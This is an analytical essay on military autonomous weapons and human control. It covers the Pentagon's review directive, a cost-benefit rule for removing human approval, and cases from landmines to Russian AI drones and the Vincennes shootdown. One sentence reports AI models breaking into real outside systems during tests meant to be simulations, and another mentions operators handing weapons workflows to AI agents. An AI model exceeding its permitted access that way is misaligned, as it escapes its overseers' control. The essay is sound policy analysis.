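Suppose the US Army wants a new munition that, like the Harpy, hunts radars by itself. Officials first decide whether it needs the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons, such as a Phalanx on a warship, are also exempt if they attack only objects and defend crewed ships, occupied bases or uncrewed vehicles. The new munition needs the review because it is an offensive weapon that nobody supervises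 after launch.

Three people must then approve the munition before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior officer. According to the Department of Defense, they verify that the design

- lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force
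- will complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator
- accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- minimises the probability and consequences of failures.

They also check that testers have a realistic plan and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The radar-hunting weapon might meet the time requirement by ditching itself at the end of its hour.

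Testers then try the munition against an adaptive adversary and look for unanticipated behaviour. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel, which previously accepted plans but now needs results. Its members verify that crews understand the munition's limits, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, that someone will monitor changes in the conditions of use, and that the lawyers have finished their review. If the army later makes substantial changes to the munition's algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs both approvals again.

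This list is demanding, but less so than people often think. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many officials believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Horowitz explains that the directive does not require a human in the loop, ban any type of autonomous weapon, or limit research, prototyping or experiments. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, likewise reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and many clarifications but no major new restrictions.

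Horowitz describes a future missile that a pilot fires where radio links do not work. Its seeker uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for a target, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks the missile meets the directive's standard because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched it. Yet the directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. It is hard to see how this missile could satisfy that principle unless its designers have programmed it to detect its own errors.

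According to an essay in the magazine Providence, the directive does not define "appropriate" human judgement but does name the senior officials who must decide whether a weapon allows it. The same panel could approve a weapon one year and reject a similar one the next without breaking the rule. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although the directive's testing requirements and the legal review under other rules would still apply.

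Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the panel has been. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cited congressional research from 2019 that identified no weapon that had gone through the senior review, and an official who declined in 2023 to say whether any had done so since. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely silent on the subject. The review supports the claim that armed forces refuse uncontrollable weapons only if the panel sometimes withholds approval, and the public cannot check whether it does.

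### Two meanings of "unacceptable"

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is sensible, since any weapon that attacks could hit the wrong target, but it also lets the acceptable level of risk depend on the mission.

The two-premise argument works only if "acceptable" has the same meaning throughout. If an unacceptable risk is one that armed forces refuse to take, the premise about what they field is true by definition, but the premise about weapons free of human involvement assumes the argument's conclusion. Neither premise then depends on how dangerous a weapon is. If an army fielded a machine that killed a hundred bystanders in every battle, the risk would count as acceptable under this definition.

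Someone could instead set a limit in advance, such as one unintended attack in 1,000 missions, and testers could then investigate whether a weapon exceeds it. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", though it gives no figures. But with a fixed limit, the premise that armed forces never field what they cannot control is no longer true by definition. It becomes a prediction that they will respect the limit even when doing so means losing battles, and they might not.

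The argument sounds stronger than it is because each meaning is plausible where it is used. Armies field only what they accept, and a machine that nobody controls is probably very dangerous. These claims could both be true even if an army knew how dangerous the machine was and accepted it anyway.

### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a force can build the same drone with or without a radio link through which a person approves each attack. It removes the need for approval if

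(*a* − *r*) × *V* > *H*

Here *a* is the drone's chance of completing its mission without approval, and *r* is its chance with approval by radio. *V* is the value of completing the mission, and *H* is the expected extra harm when nobody checks each attack. Both use the same point scale. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *r* | *a* | *V* | Gain from removing approval | *H* | Choice |
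|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio works, war going well | 50% | 60% | 100 | 10 | 20 | Keep approval |
| Enemy jams the radio | 10% | 60% | 100 | 50 | 20 | Remove approval |
| Radio works, war going badly | 50% | 60% | 300 | 30 | 20 | Remove approval |

The drone does slightly better without approval even when the radio works, because one operator can handle only a few drones at once. The extra harm is 20 points in every row, so the drone has not become any safer. Jamming makes a drone that needs approval less effective, and losing the war makes success more valuable. Either change is enough to make the force accept a risk it previously refused. Horowitz expects US forces to have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, so their planners already have to consider jamming.

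The rule also includes only the harm that the force chooses to count, and the people most exposed to the weapon have no say in that choice. Suppose 16 of the 20 points are harm to civilians and 4 are harm to the force's own troops. A force that gives civilian harm a quarter of its full weight would count only 8 points, and would remove approval even with a working radio and the war going well.

A force could refuse in all three situations if it set a ceiling, such as never accepting more than 15 points of extra harm, whatever the gain. The argument depends on armed forces setting such ceilings and keeping to them. Some exist. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. France's rejection of weapons that rewrite their own rules is meant as another ceiling.

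But the French committee did not trust commanders to respect the limits in every case. It conceded that in exceptional circumstances, letting a weapon override its limits could bring an advantage and so be "an acceptable option to military command". It therefore wanted technical and organisational safeguards that would hold even then. The Pentagon has resisted limits set by its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which would prevent a company from keeping a restriction like Anthropic's.

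The rule does support the argument against whole-life autonomy. A force that doesn't need a person to approve each attack can save time and operate without a radio link. It would gain very little by also removing the human decision to launch, which a commander can make before an enemy jams communications, and even less by removing political direction. Removing them could also lead to a war that the government never chose. Armed forces are unlikely to accept that risk for so little gain. But by the same reasoning, they have a motive to adopt engagement autonomy, which is what most campaigners are worried about.

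### Rivals, mistakes and armed groups

An armed force's rivals can change almost every number in the rule by jamming its radios, threatening it with defeat, and giving it more to lose by waiting for better tests. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI prioritized faster adoption to achieve "Military AI Dominance". Gallego's letter quotes the presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 as aiming to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum gave the department 90 days to make the update, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it also required yearly reviews afterward to keep up with advances in AI.

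The Pentagon's efforts against enemy drones show the pressure of a particular threat. In October, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat. A memo the next month, covered in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), aimed to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. This is modest evidence, because many of these weapons are defensive and might be exempt from the senior review anyway, and a faster process is not always a laxer one. A yearly review could even tighten the rules. Still, officials are weighing the length of the approval process against the threat, much as the rule would predict.

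Rivalry affects even a country that has renounced fully autonomous weapons. The French committee wants France never to use them, but to continue its research so that it can defend itself against an enemy who does. That seems prudent, but a future government in a losing war would inherit much of the knowledge needed to build them.

Defenders of the argument can rightly answer that even in an arms race, a weapon that attacks its owner's troops is not useful, and a force that knew its weapon was likely to do this would hold back. But armed forces act on the risk they perceive, and Conroy says that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and depends on a force's objectives. A force that has tested a weapon only in good weather against a cooperative opponent can sincerely believe that it controls the weapon. Wood assumes that states are at least trying to obey the law, but a well-meaning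 force can make this mistake too.

The claim that armed forces never field what they cannot control is false if even one does so by mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten armed forces assess the same uncontrollable weapon, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it can control it. The chance that at least one of them fields the weapon is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though each force would most likely refuse. The first to field it will tend to be the one that most underestimated the risk, and its rivals may then feel they have to follow.

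The argument applies less to armed groups that have no weapons lawyers, test ranges or review panels. Conroy notes that fighters in Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar already adapt commercial drones with AI functions, and that poorer forces depend on whatever infrastructure companies or allies will give them. Leaders of such groups share some of the same motives as generals, since they usually want their followers and weapons to obey them. But the French committee saw no reason to think that terrorist groups, or some states, would refrain from seeking fully autonomous weapons, in some circumstances even if the weapons endangered their own troops.

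If fielding an uncontrollable weapon is enough to make a force irresponsible, then responsible forces never field one by definition. Using Conroy's mention of "responsible militaries" to set these cases aside in this way would not make anyone safer.

### Who in the organisation has control

The philosopher Paul Dumouchel also thinks that nobody wants fully autonomous weapons, but he gives a less flattering explanation of why armed forces resist them. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dumouchel (2021) argues that these systems compete with people as decision makers. They change the chain of command in ways that help some officers and hurt others, so whether a force accepts them depends partly on its internal power struggles. His example is the US Air Force, where pilots hold most of the power and strongly oppose fully autonomous combat aircraft. The pilots may have good reasons to distrust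 such aircraft, but the aircraft also threaten their jobs.

Resistance of this kind can weaken when an organisation changes. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up its own component. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had set near-term deadlines for the work by early December. Officers who build their careers in the new command will presumably have as much reason to want autonomous weapons as pilots have to oppose them.

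Dumouchel also argues that such weapons tend to concentrate control instead of removing it. They need maintenance crews, data analysts, radar operators and others, many of them far from the fighting, whom Dumouchel calls "absent warrior combatants". So more people contribute to each attack, even though fewer decide on it. Senior leaders can watch an operation from thousands of kilometres away and intervene directly, without going through subordinates who might refuse.

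The same leaders can then admit to a strike without much fear of the consequences. An enemy can put a captured pilot on trial but not a captured drone, and no foreign court is likely to get hold of an American president. Dumouchel concludes that the problem is a gap in accountability, not in responsibility. Everyone knows who ordered the strike, but nobody can make that person answer for it. Fear of liability is therefore also a weaker restraint, because it has the least effect on the people with the most power over the weapon.

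Members of an armed force do not all see a weapon in the same way, so it is misleading to speak of the risk that the force as a whole accepts. A captain may regard a weapon as uncontrollable because only headquarters can command it, while a general may prefer it to a battalion for the same reason. If the general decides, the force can field a weapon that many of its officers do not trust.

Much of Dumouchel's evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, and it may not carry over to weapons that attack without approval. A president can micromanage a drone over Yemen only through a working communications link, but many forces want autonomous weapons because they expect to lose such links. Hepworth and colleagues think the growing volume of data is pushing armies towards less centralised command. But headquarters could centralise control before the fighting starts by writing the target profiles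 and operating limits for thousands of weapons at once. Local commanders would then have less influence over how those weapons fought than they have over their soldiers, and unlike soldiers, the weapons could not question an order that made no sense on the ground.

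## What armed forces have fielded

If the argument from military organisation is right, no armed force will field a weapon it cannot control. The weapons that forces have bought, used and rejected provide evidence on this, but few cases are clear. Armies drop some weapons because they cost too much or do not work, so a cancellation supports the argument only if officials were worried about control. A weapon in service counts against the argument only if the force gave up the choice of targets and had good reason to think this was dangerous.

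### Two weapons the United States gave up

The US Navy brought an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile into service in the early 1980s and withdrew it about a decade later. A crew could fire it at a Soviet warship more than 400 km away, over the horizon, using a position that an aircraft or another ship had reported. The missile took roughly half an hour to fly that far, and in that time a warship at 30 knots could travel about 28 km. So the missile flew a search pattern when it arrived and attacked a ship that its sensors classified as the target.

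People had chosen which ship to attack, but the missile might come across a neutral merchant ship first. That danger is one of the usual explanations for the withdrawal, but by the early 1990s the Soviet fleet was also no longer much of a threat, and the navy had more use for Tomahawks that could hit targets on land. The navy never fired the missile in combat, so nobody knows how often it would have attacked the wrong ship. The case therefore supports the prediction only weakly.

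A better example is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American cruise missile meant to loiter over a battlefield until it found something that looked like a tank, a missile launcher or a group of soldiers. Gubrud (2015), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the programme ended in 2005 amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality. Officials did worry about control, and they stopped the weapon before it could kill the wrong people. But because they had all three concerns at once, the case doesn't show whether they would have cancelled a reliable and lawful missile just because nobody could call it back.

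Neither decision became a lasting rule. By 2015 Lockheed Martin was starting to produce the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among several and plan its final approach without contact with a person. American bombers began carrying it in 2018. In 2013 Gubrud had asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would have required a senior review, and got no answer. The Pentagon later confirmed to a New York Times reporter that it classified the missile as semi-autonomous.

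Better sensors may well have made the risk acceptable, as a defender of the prediction could argue, since a missile that can tell a warship from a cruise liner is safer than one that cannot. But the missile's computer still compares what it detects with a database and attacks if the match scores above a threshold. Gubrud points out that nobody can set that threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. For about 25 years the navy went without missiles that search for ships by themselves, and then it accepted a better one.

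### Mines and homing torpedoes

Landmines are the oldest weapons with engagement autonomy still in wide use. Armies have tried to limit the danger by marking and mapping minefields, but fences fall down, maps get lost, and floods can move the mines. Armies laid mines in enormous numbers despite knowing this.

More than 160 states joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, largely because of the harm mines had already done to civilians. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Mines were no safer than before, but these governments now thought they might need them, which fits the decision rule in the previous section.

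An army that lays a mine knows it will explode if someone steps on it but cannot predict who that will be, which weakens the argument that a mine is under control because its behaviour is so predictable. Federico Borsari, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls mines and traditional homing weapons "automatic" and keeps "autonomous" for weapons that adapt to their surroundings.

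The German navy's Wren torpedo, which U-boats first used in 1943, steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when and in which direction to fire it, but it could then turn towards a louder ship than the intended target, or back towards the U-boat. To reduce the danger to the U-boat, designers kept the homing device switched off for the first few hundred metres, and the navy ordered crews to dive and keep quiet after firing. Allied ships began towing noisemakers to lure the torpedo away. Historians have suspected it of sinking one or two of the U-boats that fired it, though the evidence is uncertain.

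In this case, even the fear of hitting its own vessels led the German navy only to adopt safer procedures. It was losing the fight against the convoys' escorts and did not wait for a torpedo that could distinguish friendly vessels from enemy ones.

Specialists disagree about whether the Wren was autonomous. Gubrud reports that Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz used it to show the consequence of a broad definition. If homing torpedoes count, armed forces have had autonomous weapons for so long that the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud counts them anyway, arguing that any weapon that needs no further human intervention is autonomous in operation and that the fuss is about future weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, the answer depends on whether the crew had picked out a particular ship, which some crews probably did and others did not.

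### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system tested whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general staff, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

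According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet leadership had considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. This supports the prediction more than either American case does, because the Soviet Union kept three officers in the system despite strong reasons to remove them. It feared a surprise attack that might leave no one to give orders, and a machine would have been more certain to retaliate than frightened officers.

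Still, Perimeter removed people from several steps in a launch. The rockets could launch missiles without any action by the crews in the silos. The duty officers would have had only minutes to decide, no superior to consult, and little information beyond what the system's own sensors provided. They might have approved the launch because those sensors indicated that everyone else was dead. Perimeter is more a command system than a weapon, since planners had chosen the missiles' targets long before. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, and by their account a person was in the loop, so it lacked engagement autonomy.

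### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted down people in Libya without orders, perhaps for the first time anywhere. The drone was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The Tripoli government's forces had used it in 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's retreating fighters.

The reports came from two sentences by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The second sentence describes what the weapons could do. Neither sentence describes a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or mentions anyone killed in such an attack.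 The phrase "remotely engaged" might suggest that an operator was involved.

Borsari's account for CEPA casts doubt on the claim that the Kargu drone was used autonomously. The panel could not provide evidence that anyone had used an autonomous mode. STM, the manufacturer, said the drone uses computer vision to identify and track targets but needs a person to engage them. An engineer who had worked directly on the Kargu told Borsari in October 2023 that it was not programmed to attack without human supervision.

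The manufacturer and its engineer had an interest in saying this, because a reputation for uncontrolled killing might put off some buyers and regulators. Software can also change between versions, so the engineer's statement may not settle what a drone in Libya could do in 2020. But nobody has shown that the Kargu-2 attacked by itself, and the burden of proof is on those who say it did.

### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

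There is much more evidence from the war in Ukraine. Most attack drones there have a pilot who watches a video feed and steers by radio. The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, where jammers near the target are strongest and the ground starts to block the signal. Both armies have therefore added small computers that can take over at this point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the computer tracks its image from frame to frame, and the drone flies into it even if the link has gone.

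Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS estimated in early 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of almost seven. The company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That figure doesn't show how many attacks used the kits, but it does show that the technology had gone well beyond trials.

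These drones do not have engagement autonomy, because a person selects the target. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off or correct the attack, even if a soldier in the marked vehicle climbs out to surrender or the computer starts following a car beside it instead. The link is usually lost only seconds before impact, so the extra danger is small, while the military gain is very large. The rapid spread of this kind of guidance is therefore weak evidence of whether armies would accept a serious loss of control.

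Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, went slightly further towards full autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes small quadcopters that could adjust their routes after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate automatically on impact. Pilots still chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The targets were also bombers parked on military airfields, which are much easier to tell apart from civilians than most targets in a large war.

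In October 2026 the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe reported on something closer to full engagement autonomy. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Without an operator now"; Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces use AI at the front. The title suggests a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, but someone quoted in the article praises the AI for detecting a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and putting a square around it. That describes a system whose pilot is still watching a screen. Ukrainian units may well be using both kinds of system, and a drone that can draw the square needs little more software to attack whatever is inside it.

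In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe described the drones both sides had used in combat as semi-autonomous, but thought hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

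### Russian drones that choose

Some Russian drones already seem able to select targets, not just finish an attack that a pilot began. In February 2025 Russia started using the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, its sensors and software let it work where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

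In August 2026, Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times report, wrote that a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Unusually, the wreckage contained some evidence of how the drone selected its target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer module with object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable.

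People had still built the drone, written or trained the software that determined what it would look for, and launched it towards a city. As far as anyone has reported, they had not chosen where it struck or the three people it killed. This is the best-documented case so far of a modern weapon that selected its own target and killed civilians, although nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine's side.

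The attacks on Kyiv in early December were larger. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia struck the city on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Because drones are easier to shoot down by day, Luzghin thinks Russia was using the city as a test range, to adjust the drones' optical guidance and study the results in videos residents put online. If so, Russia was using an inhabited city for testing that is supposed to happen before a weapon enters service.

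The technology is cheap. Kryzhanivska writes that the systems can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer popular with hobbyists, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's long-range weapons made with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that part of the method dates back to at least the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles were comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. AIN states that Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to a target and keep following it after the link fails, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for the existence of drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets.

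People also decide what such a drone does when it is jammed. The Ukrainian article *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* summarises a Financial Times report in which Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described two possibilities. Under the standard program, a jammed drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. Under another, it strikes anywhere. A programmer could instead have made the drone crash in a field or a river, though that would have wasted it.

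On 3 December a jet drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential district of Kyiv and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in an apartment block. Nobody has shown whether software or a Russian planner chose these buildings. The answer might also matter little to the people who sent the drones. A force that mainly wants to frighten a city, rather than hit a particular power station, loses little when its drone picks another building. It could truthfully say that it had not given up any control it wanted. If armies keep control of their weapons, as predicted, this protects civilians only when the army cares which target it hits.

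### American programmes and the order of June 2026

The United States has shown more restraint. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could follow a selected target by itself if it lost its link, but people flew the earlier versions until the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones are a clearer example because they can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks as a group, with one person supervising. Yet an operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends both on what it can do and on whether people choose to let it act.

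The Altius is good evidence for the prediction, because people could have given it engagement autonomy and did not. It also shows how quickly they could reverse that decision. A force that requires human approval for a drone that could operate without it only has to drop the requirement, whereas a force that refused to build a missile would first have to build one. Gubrud raised this problem about weapons that only need a human to say "Go", since engineers could easily modify them to work without that command.

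Just Security found no report showing that the US military has used an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, although the Pentagon has not directly denied having one. One project, Whiplash, is developing armed jet skis that could eventually select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that some American military leaders think the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia may already have developed them.

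The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and complains that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also gave the national security agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

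The order still requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Read strictly, this would rule out a missile that nobody can reach after launch, but the words "as needed" could allow an official to decide that such a missile needs no correction. The order also calls for a test range for military AI and standard testing methods, which could help to find dangerous weapons before they enter service.

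Much of what the policy says about control concerns companies. Agencies must make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. From the government's point of view, this increases human control, since a general would not want a company to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. But it also removes one group of people who might have stopped a weapon from being misused.

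The order rescinded the previous administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance, which had banned using AI to take people out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The ban was one of the few absolute limits on military AI, and it had lasted less than two years. The separate promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did not depend on the ban, so rescinding it does not show that the United States intends to automate a nuclear launch.

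A force can also lose control unintentionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how the company's AI models broke into real outside systems during tests meant to be simulations.

Since the order, the Pentagon has reorganised to buy far more drones. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that in July it put its offensive and defensive unmanned systems under one manager. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, described as a way to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services. A memo from the end of November set a deadline of 7 January for choosing a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation, but Vincent reported that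 the memo's writers expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers as necessary if Congress does not provide it.

The command's name could mislead people about its weapons. Its official mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft can have a remote pilot who approves every shot. A large fleet would still make engagement autonomy more tempting. The Pentagon would need thousands of pilots and radio links to control thousands of drones one by one, and that expense would offset some of the savings from buying cheap drones.

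### The tally

The weapons above, together with the Harpy, make 16 cases. The table sorts them by engagement autonomy.

| Engagement autonomy | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Landmines; Harpy | 2 |
| Reported, with limited evidence | Russia's V2U; the Zaporizhzhia drone; some of the drones used against Kyiv; Ukrainian drones that attack without an operator | 4 |
| Disputed | Wren torpedo; anti-ship Tomahawk; Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile; Kargu-2 in Libya | 4 |
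| No, because a person chose the target or approved the attack | Perimeter; Ukrainian drones that finish an attack; Spiderweb drones; Switchblade 600; Altius | 5 |
| Intended, but never fielded | LOCAAS | 1 |

Armed forces fielded 15 of the 16 weapons. Between two and ten of those 15 had engagement autonomy, depending on how many of the reported and disputed cases one accepts. None had whole-life autonomy, because people decided to build every one of these weapons and chose where to send or place each one that entered service. For example, a crew launched the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

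These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so neither figure is a rate. Weapons that officials rejected on paper rarely become famous, so the list probably understates how often armed forces hold back. It also leaves out the many defensive guns and missiles that can fire by themselves. Including them would raise the first figure, while a stricter definition would lower it. CEPA's Borsari reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that learn and change their own rules, and found no evidence of any on a battlefield. Even the Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours, does not meet that standard, because a person sets the area and the radio frequencies beforehand.

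The claim that armed forces would never field such weapons is false as a prediction about engagement autonomy. Two certain cases refute it, and mines and the Wren show that forces have sometimes accepted serious danger to civilians and to their own crews. The lack of any known case of whole-life autonomy fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because no government is known to have been able to field such a weapon and decided against it. The Soviet Union may be an exception, but its automatic version of Perimeter would still have had human designers and leaders to switch it on.

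Human involvement may be declining fastest at the design stage. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report which found that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, although the operators had still decided that they wanted a weapon.

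## People in the process who do not control the outcome

Many weapons now in service have an operator who must approve each attack or who can stop one. Those who call fully autonomous weapons an illusion treat these operators, like the designers and commanders before them, as evidence of human control. Critics answer that this control may be illusory, because an operator can approve an attack without the time or information to judge it. Much of the evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic weapons since the late 1970s.

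### Six seconds to object

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles, such as the Phalanx; eleven, such as the Patriot, defend a wider area; and six mainly intercept ballistic missiles. Where they could find the figures, Bode and Watts recorded how many targets each system can handle at once and how quickly, in automatic mode, it can attack a target after detecting it.

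Five of the short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds to react. The Russian S-400, which covers a wider area, needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. A supervisor can still veto an attack in that time, but Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can think the decision through. Designers automated tasks through small upgrades over several decades, and crews went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces came to accept this as a normal human role without openly debating it. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome are still under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow an override.

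The catalogue relies on manufacturers' brochures, press reports and other public sources, and Bode and Watts call their entries indicative. The figures also describe what the machines can do, while the rules on when crews should use automatic mode are mostly secret. And for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, limits the crew sets beforehand may be a better form of control than a veto. The more troubling evidence comes from four cases in which crews shot down aircraft they should have spared. Bode and Watts chose these cases because they were prominent failures, so the cases show how control can break down but not how often.

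### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis system, whose radar can track more than a hundred objects at once, but its crew had never used Aegis in combat. A year earlier the captain of another American ship, the USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing before it hit his ship and killed 37 sailors. The navy had then given its captains more freedom to shoot first.

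The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47, shortly after taking off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Aegis showed the crew the aircraft's position and movement but could not identify its type. They took it for an F-14 fighter coming straight at them. They sent warnings on military and civilian channels and treated the silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

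Aegis had first labelled the airliner as track 4474. It then automatically switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using, and gave 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Captain Will Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the American aircraft's altitude, which is probably why crew members told Rogers that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The display showed that it was climbing, but no senior officer checked. According to Bode and Watts, Rogers decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes after the airliner first appeared. The ship launched the missiles about three minutes later.

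The frigate Sides had the same radar data as the Vincennes through a link between the two ships' computers. Its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire. The frigate's specialists identified the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes launched its missiles.

Rogers was fully in the loop, since the missiles would not have been launched without his order. He relied on his crew, who had the altitude wrong, rather than on Aegis, which had it right. He had a few minutes, during a gunfight, to check what his crew told him, and the way the tracks were numbered made that harder. The captain of the Sides reached the right answer without Aegis, so the task was not beyond human judgement. The navy spent seven years researching the crew's mistakes and redesigned parts of the display.

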